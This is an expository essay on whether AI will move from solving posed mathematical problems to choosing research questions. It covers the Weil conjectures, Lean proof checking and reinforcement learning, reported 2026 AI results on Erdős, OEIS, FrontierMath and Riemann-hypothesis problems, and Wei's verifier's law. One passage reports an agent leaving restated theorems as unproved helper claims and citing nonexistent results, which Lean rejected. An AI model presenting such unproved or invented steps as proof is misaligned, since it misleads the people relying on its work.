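# Solving Posed Mathematical Problems and Choosing Research Questions: Two Forecasts for AI

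## What it means to solve a problem and to choose one

Mathematical research consists of finding questions and settling them by proof, and AI systems now do a good deal of the settling. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will soon also raise new questions that mathematicians find worth pursuing.

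A *posed problem* is a mathematical question that someone has stated precisely enough that a proof, disproof or answer would settle it. *Problem selection* means deciding which questions to state or pursue. It includes deciding which definitions to introduce, since nobody can ask how prime numbers are distributed before someone has defined them.

### The steps of research

Moradifam describes research as moving through intuition, false starts and partial computations, and only later becoming a proof, so any list of steps is tidier than the actual work. A list still helps us see how much someone has done before a solver begins.

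| Step | What a mathematician does | Who does it for a posed problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Spots a pattern or an oddity, often in worked examples | The poser |
| Defining | Introduces the objects needed to express the pattern | The poser, though a solver may need more |
| Stating | Writes a claim precise enough to be true or false | The poser |
| Choosing | Decides that this question deserves time and others do not | The poser, and whoever passes the problem on |
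| Proving | Finds an argument or a counterexample | The solver |
| Checking | Confirms every step | The solver, other readers or a computer |
| Explaining | Shows why the result holds and what else it bears on | The solver and others, sometimes for years |

The division is less clear in the second row. To solve a hard problem, a mathematician may have to go back and invent definitions, which is problem selection on a smaller scale. The Weil conjectures, which the French mathematician André Weil published in 1949, are a good example because different people carried out the steps and most of the dates are on record.

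### The Weil conjectures, step by step

One equation can have very different solutions in different number systems. Frenkel (2013), in *The Weil Conjectures*, uses the example x² + y² = 1, whose solutions form a circle in the real numbers and a sphere in the complex numbers. Weil studied solutions in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. The remainders 0 to 4 on division by 5 form such a field. This field is contained in larger fields with 25 elements, 125 elements and so on, and an equation has finitely many solutions in each.

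Take y² = x³ + x. Over the five-element field it has three solutions, and geometers add one point "at infinity", which makes four. Over the 25-element field the count is 32, and over the 125-element field it is 148. A single formula gives all of these. Over the field with 5ᵐ elements the count is

5ᵐ + 1 − αᵐ − βᵐ, with α = 1 + 2i and β = 1 − 2i,

where i is the square root of −1. Both α and β have absolute value √5. In the complex numbers, the same equation describes the surface of a doughnut. Topologists characterize a surface by its Betti numbers, which roughly count its independent holes in each dimension, and for the doughnut these are 1, 2 and 1. The formula has a matching set of terms: the 1, the pair α and β, and the 5ᵐ.

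Helmut Hasse proved the statement about absolute values for equations of this type in the 1930s, and Weil extended it to all curves in the 1940s. The observation that led further came from equations in many variables. In *Numbers of Solutions of Equations in Finite Fields* (1949), Weil used the counts for one family of equations to form a power series and found that the series came from a ratio of polynomials. He could calculate the degree of one of those polynomials, A, by arithmetic. Pierre Dolbeault worked out the Betti numbers of the shapes that such equations define over the complex numbers, and the same A appeared there.

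Weil then stated the general claim for shapes of any dimension without singular points. The series should always come from a ratio of polynomials, and that ratio should have a certain symmetry. The numbers corresponding to α and β should have absolute value q^(h/2), where q is the size of the field and h is the dimension of the associated hole. The degrees of the polynomials should, with few exceptions, equal the Betti numbers of the corresponding complex shape. He wrote that he knew all this for curves but had been unable to prove it in higher dimensions. Mathematicians call the part about absolute values the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields, after Bernhard Riemann's older conjecture about the primes.

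Very little in the paper suggested that the question was important. Weil wrote in the introduction that the paper would offer nothing new, except perhaps in presentation, and would end with some conjectures, which begin on the eleventh of its twelve pages. According to Milne's history of the subject, *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (2015), one reviewer took the paper for an exposition of known results. A single careless review is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole saw, but it does show that a trained reader could read the paper and miss one of the most productive questions of the century.

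The obstacle to a proof was a missing definition. Betti numbers count holes in a continuous shape, but the solutions over a finite field are separate points. Weil just called the degrees of his polynomials "Betti numbers". As Milne points out, cohomology, the algebraic machinery topologists use to count holes, appears nowhere in the paper, though Weil certainly knew that it would explain the pattern. The explanation uses a map that raises every coordinate to the q-th power. The points that are back where they started after m applications of the map are exactly the solutions over the field with qᵐ elements. Topologists already had a formula that counts the fixed points of a map from how the map acts on a shape's holes. If someone could define holes for these separate points in a way that kept the usual rules, they could use the formula, and much of what Weil had conjectured would follow.

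That took until the 1960s. In a seminar in April 1958, Jean-Pierre Serre found a good definition for holes of the lowest dimension. Alexander Grothendieck told him it would work in all dimensions, but did not see how to start. When Grothendieck came to Harvard in 1961, Michael Artin asked whether he might think about the problem, and Artin proved the first theorem. The two organized the 1963–64 seminar that developed the theory now called étale cohomology. Its key definition broadens the idea of an open subset. Algebraic shapes have too few open subsets to reveal their holes, and Grothendieck saw that he could use suitable maps into a shape instead. By 1964 he had the fixed-point formula he needed, and the main thing left to prove was the claim about absolute values.

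Meanwhile, in 1959, Bernard Dwork surprised other mathematicians by proving the first of Weil's claims, the one about ratios of polynomials, with elementary methods and no cohomology. The search for the new theory continued because the other claims still needed it. Milne adds that the theory was of interest well beyond the series Weil had studied.

Pierre Deligne finished the proof of the Weil conjectures in 1973. Grothendieck had proposed proving them through further conjectures of his own, and most specialists came to believe that this was the only way. Deligne judged those further conjectures intractable. In a 2013 conversation that Milne transcribes, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked Deligne how he could have known that the problem was worth working on. Deligne answered that he had read about a method of Robert Rankin's from the theory of automorphic forms, a subject that then looked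 separate. The easy results in that theory missed the desired exponent by a half, and Rankin's missed it by a quarter. Deligne tried the idea on the Weil conjectures, succeeded with one new class of shapes, and from then on felt confident that he could complete the proof. When Gowers asked whether it was just good luck that he knew both subjects, Deligne emphatically said yes.

Deligne chose his method, which case to tackle first and when to abandon the accepted plan, but he did not have to choose the problem, which had been posed in print 24 years earlier.

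### Fruitful before it had an answer

The *fruitfulness* of a question is how much worthwhile later mathematics it leads to. By that measure, the Weil conjectures were already fruitful long before 1973, because the attempt to prove them had produced étale cohomology. Milne remarks that today's specialists have trouble imagining a time without it. The proof led to further results, and when the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters (2013) awarded Deligne the Abel Prize, it credited the conjectures with many important applications in number theory, including the solution of the Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture about automorphic forms.

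The constructions people build to attack a big conjecture often turn out to be more valuable than the theorem, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Subtle Art of the Mathematical Conjecture*. Even a false conjecture can be valuable. For two millennia people tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, and the discovery that this is impossible led to non-Euclidean geometry. Just stating a conjecture can also require a lot of new mathematics. Mazur (1997), in *Conjecture*, gives the example of the Beilinson conjectures, which hold a field of research together even though they may be unresolved.

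These examples call for caution because they are all successes. People rarely write the history of a question that leads nowhere, so the examples show that fruitfulness can come early, but not how often anyone predicts it correctly.

### How a computer checks a proof, and how a score trains a model

For most of history, people checked proofs by reading them. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check them line by line. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone first defines an even number in Lean's notation as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. They then state the claim and write the proof. The proof starts with two even numbers, a + a and b + b, and must show that their sum equals c + c for some whole number c. The writer chooses c = a + b. A small core program checks whether (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b) under the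 rules of arithmetic it has been given, and it rejects the proof if any step lacks a justification. A research-level proof may need many thousands of such steps, but the program checks them all in the same way.

Lean checks a proof against the statement as someone typed it. If that statement relied on a mistaken definition of "even", Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong thing, so a person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended question. Lean also doesn't check whether the question was worth answering, and would accept a correct sum of two arbitrary thousand-digit numbers as well as a proof of a famous theorem.

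This kind of checking matters for AI because it is used in *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and a verifier scores each attempt. A verifier is any procedure, human or mechanical, that scores a proposed answer. The training program then uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that control its output, to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

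Suppose a model writes eight proofs of one statement and Lean accepts two. Each accepted proof scores 1 and each rejected one 0, for an average of 1/4. One common scheme compares every attempt with that average, so the accepted proofs get +3/4 and the rejected ones −1/4. The parameters then move in the direction

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ),

where rᵢ is the score of attempt yᵢ, r̄ is the average score, p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to that attempt, and ∇ log p(yᵢ) is the change in the parameters that would raise this probability fastest. It is the same sort of step that Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* compares to walking on a hillside along the steepest slope, taken uphill instead of down. If all eight proofs fail, every score equals the average, the sum is zero, and the model learns nothing from that statement.

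The method therefore needs scores that vary and are available during training. Lean can supply them quickly. Nothing comparable existed in 1949 to score the quality of Weil's question, and the reviewer's verdict would have been a poor training signal.

### What the forecasts disagree about

A *research program* is a connected series of questions, definitions and results that several people pursue over years. An *AI-originated research program* is one that began with questions or definitions from an AI system, which others then took up. It still qualifies if people write every proof, but not if a person asks the opening question and AI does all the rest.

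Two lesser achievements are easy to confuse with starting a research program. One is a variation on a known problem, such as changing the exponents in one of Weil's equations and counting the solutions again, where the definitions and the reason for caring both come from somebody else. The other is a new conjecture, which is a bigger step but remains a single result if one person proves it and nobody builds on it. Weil's own page of conjectures was only a set of claims when it appeared. It became the start of a program because Serre, Grothendieck, Artin and others took it up, and work on étale cohomology didn't begin until nine years later. An AI system could likewise have already written conjectures that will start a program, and nobody would be able to tell yet.

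Two explanations of AI's progress lead to different expectations about solving problems and choosing them. On the *verifiability account*, the easier a task's results are to check, the sooner AI masters it. The AI researcher Jason Wei has stated this idea as a law. On the *taste account*, choosing problems depends on what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgment that its holder cannot fully put into words. On this account, AI training does not supply that knowledge, so the gap between solving and choosing lasts.

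Both explanations fit the record of solved problems. The problems had answers that people could check, as the verifiability account requires. People had also already chosen the problems, so the solver did not need *research taste*, the ability to judge in advance which questions will be fruitful. Because these two conditions nearly always occur together, another solved conjecture is weak evidence of which one mattered.

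The two accounts can lead to different forecasts of what comes next. On its own, the verifiability account also implies that AI will lag at choosing problems, because evidence that a question was fruitful arrives so late. It implies that AI will soon originate research programs only if we add the premise that good choices of question can soon be checked or learned in some other way. That premise contradicts the taste account.

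Moradifam argues that AI may help to find promising questions, but that what the mathematical community should regard as deep or worth understanding remains a human judgment. His argument is more about who has the authority to judge than about what AI can do. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Quanta Magazine that he expects AI tools to produce mathematics better than any human's "in many measurable ways" within 20 years. The two views are compatible unless fruitfulness can also be measured.

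## What AI has solved so far, and who chose the problems

Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from finding forgotten proofs in journals to proving the Riemann hypothesis. For almost every result in between, a person had stated the problem, and in most cases a person also decided to give it to the AI. In the few exceptions, an AI system did some of the choosing, which makes them directly relevant to the forecasts.

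### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online catalog of more than 1,200 problems that Erdős and his collaborators posed. Many take only a few lines to state, so anyone with access to a language model can paste one in. Bloom lists a problem as open when he knows of no solution, so a listed problem may already have been solved. This caused some embarrassment in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published papers he had missed. Literature searches like this produce no new proofs, but François Charton of the start-up AxiomMath told Physics World that language models have proved useful for them.

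Google DeepMind worked through the catalog more systematically. Its agent Aletheia writes ordinary mathematical prose. One component drafts a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the draft passes the check or the attempts run out. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report running Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. After AI graders and human experts reviewed the output, the team credited Aletheia with answering four open questions on its own. They rated three of the solutions as having negligible novelty and one as having minor novelty. They excluded another answer because the problem, from 1980, was nearly identical to one in a 2012 selection exam for the Chinese olympiad team.

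The solution with minor novelty was to problem 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. They considered whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that grow at least about as fast as c^(2ⁿ) for some c greater than 1, and asked whether the sum of all the fractions 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational. Aletheia proved that it must, and *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about translating finished proofs into Lean, includes an 8,513-line formal version of the proof. Feng and colleagues also say that Aletheia drove a generalization of the result, which became a research paper. The generalization is a small step from answering questions towards asking them, but it is still a variation on a known problem, since Erdős and Graham had supplied the sum, the growth condition and the reason to care.

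*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes many of the other Erdős problems that AI solved as obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them, and that could be solved by simple modifications of well-known techniques. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives a similar account of some early solutions that Liam Price and the undergraduate Kevin Barreto obtained with AI. But Price also solved problem 1196 by prompting a language model directly, and the paper that followed used a single method to resolve several conjectures. Solving a problem can therefore lead to further results even when the solver had no part in posing it.

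### Trying everything on a list

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, largely avoided choosing problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They ran their agent on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to an open-source library had translated into Lean. The agent starts from a Lean file that contains a theorem and a placeholder for its proof. A language model fills in part of the proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. The agent proved nine statements at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open questions for 56 years.

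The count of nine needs some interpretation. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from only seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants, and they consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Problem 125 illustrates the difficulty. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether these sums have positive density, which roughly means that they make up a positive share of all whole numbers. Density has several exact definitions for infinite sets. The agent found a proof under one, the team amended the statement to use another, and the agent settled that version too. Lean correctly checked both proofs, but people had to decide which statement was the right one.

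The agent failed on the other 344 statements, often by restating the theorem in slightly different words as a helper claim and leaving that claim unproved. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also relied on "established results" that did not exist. Lean rejects both kinds of proof, so these failures used computing time but produced no false theorems.

The same team also tried conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database in which contributors record sequences and guesses about them. According to *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), the team started with 2,649 open conjectures and prompted Google's language model Gemini to choose 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. The agent proved 44 of the 492 that remained after eight dropped out for technical reasons, and people reviewed the statements.

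The OEIS run is a real case of AI problem selection, since Gemini ranked human questions by criteria that included mathematical interest, though people wrote the criteria and one of them was ease of proof. It is hard to tell whether the selection was good. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific conjecturer, proposed 37% of the selected conjectures, and 47% concern sequences whose entries list no links or references. The team didn't formalize the 2,149 conjectures that Gemini didn't select, so there is nothing to compare the selection with.

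The paper also includes a problem posed by a machine. The agent proved a conjecture about graphs that Graffiti, an early automated conjecturing program, produced in 1996.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, runs a family of tests called FrontierMath. The original set, Tiers 1–4, consists of hard problems whose answers the problem writers already know. A score on it measures only the ability to solve problems. A newer set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains 50 problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI added them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, professional mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and rate how notable a solution would be. Each problem has a custom-written verifier that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem, and a mathematician confirms any success.

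It is no longer obvious who should count as having solved a problem. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported the first known Hadamard matrix with 668 rows and credited three people and Claude. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. In the same month a team that had worked with AI solved a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃, which Epoch AI marked as solved by humans. One member of the team said that some of the most important decisions were clearly human mathematical judgments, and another said that it would be practically impossible to draw a line between the human and AI contributions. In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

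Epoch AI's most direct recent score for famous open problems comes from a set that Adamczewski and Bloom built. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems then open in his catalog, aiming for the most difficult and interesting. Each of five models had a budget of $300 per problem and had to produce a complete Lean proof or disproof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other models solved none.

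Those scores, from September 2026, probably understate mathematical ability. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in prose, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument depends on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. A model could find the right argument for one of the 68 problems and run out of money before finishing the Lean proof. The pool also excluded the famous problems that AI had already solved, such as the unit distance problem.

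### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

An AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture during an evaluation on open research problems, so OpenAI had given it the question. Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and notes that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. Others used related techniques on other problems, and one follow-up paper disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Any research program that grows out of these papers will have started with a question Erdős posed.

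In August OpenAI published ten more results, from an internal version of its Astra model. They included the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the ten as "a selection" of results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. All ten come with Lean certificates. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean per problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

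A list of solved problems is valuable in itself because it shows which results are within reach. Once people knew that proving the existence of a non-sofic group was possible, two publicly available models did so in ordinary chat sessions, according to a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Mowshowitz concludes that the barrier to a result is often simply asking the right question. Here that means picking the right existing question, which takes less skill than inventing one but is still part of problem selection. Trying every existing question can replace that choice if each attempt takes little enough compute.

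OpenAI said in October that it had given its model about 4,000 problems, and it released 722 papers on 372 groups of problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average computing use at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The release included complete Lean proofs for 42%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

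The origin of the 4,000 problems matters more to the question of who chose them than any of these percentages. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Leech and colleagues explain who compiled the list. A person could have copied it from published collections, or a model could have searched the literature and ranked what it found. Leech and colleagues count 90 problems from an AI-ranked "top 500" on a separate website among the results, but they use that ranking to gauge the results' importance and don't suggest that OpenAI used it to decide what to try. The October release is strong evidence about AI's ability to solve problems, but unless OpenAI documents how it built the list, the release is almost no evidence about AI's ability to choose them.

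The Riemann hypothesis is a different case because one person stayed with one problem. Riemann proposed in 1859 that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes can be spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the problem had attracted him since his student days. He says that he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

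Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a day later, independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. No readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). So mathematicians know that the most famous conjecture in their subject is true, but the *explaining* step of research has barely begun.

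### Unpublished problems and random ones

The companies that announce these results also choose which ones to announce. Two groups of researchers designed tests in which the companies don't make that choice.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has done two experiments so far, of which the second is more formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses ten problems that came up in the contributors' own research. The contributors had proofs of at most eight pages, which they had never posted, so no model could have seen them. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help once a run had started. Thirty expert referees then graded the 39 solutions, at least two referees to each, without knowing which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it needed at most minor revisions.

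The referees' comments are more informative than the total. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the contributor's proof of an earlier, analogous result, and several solutions reused phrasing from the paper containing that proof without citing it. Many solutions worked through the routine steps in detail but covered the hard one only briefly.

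Abouzaid and colleagues also say that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things. Their test covers only proving, and they say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI finds conjectures and definitions.

For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gathered conjectures from mathematics papers that had appeared online since February 2026 and used language models to filter out those that were not really open. They then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. A GPT model tried each conjecture first. If it failed, a second model tried with access to the first attempt, and then a third. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed review by another copy of the model that had produced them. That is about 105 of the 200 conjectures, or just over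 half. No expert checked the proofs or counterexamples, so this is a much weaker standard than First Proof's.

Some of the answers also have little mathematical interest. One counterexample in number theory was the trivial group, which has one element, and another was a graph with one vertex. The people who posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases and forgot to say so. Of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review, a model classified about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Jenne and colleagues also noticed that the solutions introduced very few new definitions.

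| Case | Who stated the problems | Who picked them for the AI | Tried and solved | How people checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aletheia, late 2025 | Erdős and collaborators | DeepMind took open problems from Bloom's catalog | 700 tried, 4 open questions answered | AI grading, then experts |
| Formal search, Erdős, May 2026 | Mostly Erdős and collaborators | Nobody: every statement available in Lean | 353 tried, 9 solved | Lean, with experts reading the statements |
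| Formal search, OEIS, May 2026 | Contributors to the encyclopedia | Gemini, from 2,649 candidates | 492 tried, 44 solved | Lean, with people reading the statements |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Erdős, 1946 | OpenAI | 1 announced, no count of failures | Mathematicians, later Lean |
| First Proof, June 2026 | The contributing mathematicians | The organizers | 10 tried, 7 with a passing solution | Expert referees |
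| OpenAI's ten, August 2026 | Mathematicians | OpenAI | 10 announced, no count of failures | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | Erdős and others | Bloom | 68 tried, 2 solved by the best model | Lean |
| Random sample, 2026 | Authors of recent papers | Chance, after AI filtering | 200 tried, 125 proposed answers | Another copy of the model |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | Mathematicians | OpenAI, by an unexplained method | About 4,000 tried, 372 solved at least partly or with other progress | Lean for 42% |
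| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge | 1 announced, no count of failures | Lean, with several independent checkers |

### Ten successes out of how many?

When OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, it showed that an AI system can produce historically significant mathematics. Failures on other problems don't change that, but predicting how the system will do on another problem requires its success rate.

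A count of announced successes doesn't show how often a model succeeds. We would expect ten successes from a model that solves half of the problems it tries and tries 20, but also from one that solves one in 400 and tries 4,000, and the announcement would look the same. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the problem that only successes get announced. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) argues for a fixed problem set for the same reason, since it supplies the missing "denominator", the number of problems tried.

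But ranking these success rates would mean very little, because each depends heavily on which problems are in the pool. The October release is about 9% of the 4,000 problems, or about 6% if only full solutions count. OpenAI was using a stronger model than those in First Proof, yet its rate is far below First Proof's seven out of ten because the two lists contain different sorts of problems. First Proof's figure also combines results from four systems, and its organizers had dropped two candidate problems after preliminary tests with weaker models.

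Success rates become informative when different systems attempt the same problems. Adamczewski tested general-purpose models with a few simple tools on the 492 OEIS conjectures. The specialized agent had solved 44 of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 with a limit of $50 per conjecture. On a random subset with a $200 limit, the best model solved 44%. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. This is among the clearest measurements of improving problem-solving so far, though most mathematicians have never looked at these conjectures.

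Neither kind of number measures problem selection. Even a perfect score on every list in the table would not show which problems a system would choose itself.

### Which mathematics the models do well

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Timothy Gowers tries to work out what the solved problems had in common. He starts from the fact that nearly all the most famous results up to then had been examples or counterexamples. A model had disproved the unit distance conjecture and constructed a non-sofic group. In July, Alpöge had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

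Gowers argues that being good at statements of the form "there exists" cannot explain which problems models have solved, because proving such a statement doesn't always mean finding an example. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Written formally, the theorem begins "there exists a number N such that every odd number above it...", but nobody would say that Vinogradov had found an example of an N. Ordinary proofs also involve many searches for something that exists, such as an intermediate claim that would fill a gap in the argument.

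Gowers proposes that the explanation is the method of search. Language models know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they can try many unpromising ideas until one succeeds. That style suits some ways of finding an example, such as running through standard objects or picking one at random. It doesn't suit a method in which a mathematician leaves the object almost unspecified, starts proving that it has the desired property, and lets each obstacle narrow down what the object must be. This can take many rounds, and in each one the mathematician has to judge whether the approach is making progress.

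Gowers calls this judgment a "nose", and his impression was that current models did not quite have it. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often responded that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but not after it had happened five times without visible progress. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training data contains few examples of good and bad directions. A fast model also has less need than a person to abandon bad directions early. Gowers thought the gap might close within a year or two. His "nose" is for choosing steps within a proof rather than research questions, but research taste also involves judging a line of work before its result is known.

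Three months later, parts of this analysis look dated. Gowers had reasoned that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would have produced a flood of results. That flood came in October, with a release of 372 results. Only 78 are counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues, so the pattern Gowers set out to explain had largely disappeared. One of the general proofs shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8; nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, is also a general statement, covering every nontrivial zero. The random sample shows a smaller shift toward proofs. Counterexamples outnumbered proofs in the first two passes, but the strongest model, working on the remaining problems, proposed 11 proofs and 6 counterexamples.

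Gowers's explanation has held up better than the pattern. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, the kind of result that wide knowledge and fast search should produce. Gowers also said what would convince him that models had cleared the hurdle: a proof by a method that is new and surprising but seems natural in hindsight. He compared it to the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about how large a set of points can be without containing three in a line, after which mathematicians rushed to see what else the technique could do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might meet that standard, but nobody can tell yet because it has 17 million lines of code and no readable argument. Alpöge also guided the search, so some of the judgment about which approaches were promising may have been his.

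## What ease of checking predicts about choosing questions

The verifiability account starts by comparing the work of solving a task with the work of checking a solution. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei points out that these can differ a great deal. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other solutions take much longer to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

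According to Wei's *verifier's law*, the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei calls ease of training "proportional" to verifiability but gives no unit for either, so the law makes more sense as a claim about the order in which AI masters tasks.

### The training loop behind the law

Wei names five conditions that make a task verifiable, and each affects the training loop in which a model writes eight proofs, Lean accepts two, and training makes proofs like those two more likely. The first is *objective truth*, which means everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Without it, nobody can decide which attempts deserve the higher score. Verification should also be *fast*, which Wei takes to mean a few seconds per solution, and *scalable*, so that many solutions can be checked at once. Speed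 and scale determine how many rounds of training fit into a day. *Low noise* means the score matches the real quality of a solution as closely as possible. Finally, a *continuous reward* ranks solutions by how good they are rather than only marking them right or wrong. This makes it rarer for all eight attempts to get the same score, in which case the model would learn nothing.

A checker can help even without further training of the model. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose programs and keeps the ones that an automatic scorer rates highest. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. The goal is to solve only that problem, so machine-learning researchers' usual worry about whether a model will do as well on new problems as on the ones it trained on doesn't apply. Repeatedly drafting and checking Lean proofs, which *LLM's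 Verification Problem* (2026) also describes, works similarly.

Wei's other evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones from the past ten years meet the first four conditions. But he adds that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, since we would see much the same list of solved benchmarks if AI were just as good at tasks that are hard to score. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares measuring whatever is easy to measure to searching under a streetlight. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that benchmarks may overestimate AI's ability on long software projects because they rarely include tasks that are hard to grade. The training loop supports the law better because it gives a reason to expect the pattern.

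### Scoring the two tasks

| Wei's condition | Proving a stated theorem in Lean | Choosing a question that proves fruitful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth | Met, once people agree that the formal statement is the intended one | Partly met: some cases are clear in hindsight, but mathematicians can disagree about which later work is worthwhile |
| Fast to verify | Met for short proofs; outside mathematicians confirmed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day | Not met: work on étale cohomology began nine years after Weil's paper |
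| Scalable to verify | Met: many computers can check proofs at the same time | Not met: somebody has to work on each question, and specialists are few |
| Low noise | Met, apart from mistakes in the formal statement | Not met: the outcome depends partly on who takes up the question and what they happen to know |
| Continuous reward | Not met by a single proof, which passes or fails, though an average over many theorems gives a graded score | Partly met: fruitfulness comes in degrees, but mathematicians have no agreed scale for it |

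Judging a choice of question can take much longer than checking a solution. By 1964, 15 years after Weil published his conjectures, Grothendieck had the fixed-point formula they called for. In 15 years, a training loop that scored one batch of attempts every ten seconds would score about 47 million batches, while a loop that had to wait to see what came of Weil's question would receive one score.

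The *strict reading* of the verifiability account applies Wei's law alone to these two tasks and predicts that AI will master proving long before it masters choosing questions. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion in *Verifiability*. He asks whether a model can practice a task, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. If it can't, it has to improve through generalization, meaning skill that carries over from other tasks, or through weaker methods such as imitation. Karpathy lists creative and strategic tasks among those that lag.

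We can't tell from the strict reading how long the lag will last. The reading can also become circular, because if AI soon began to choose questions well, a defender of the law could argue that choosing must have been easy to check all along. Scoring the conditions in advance makes that argument harder to make.

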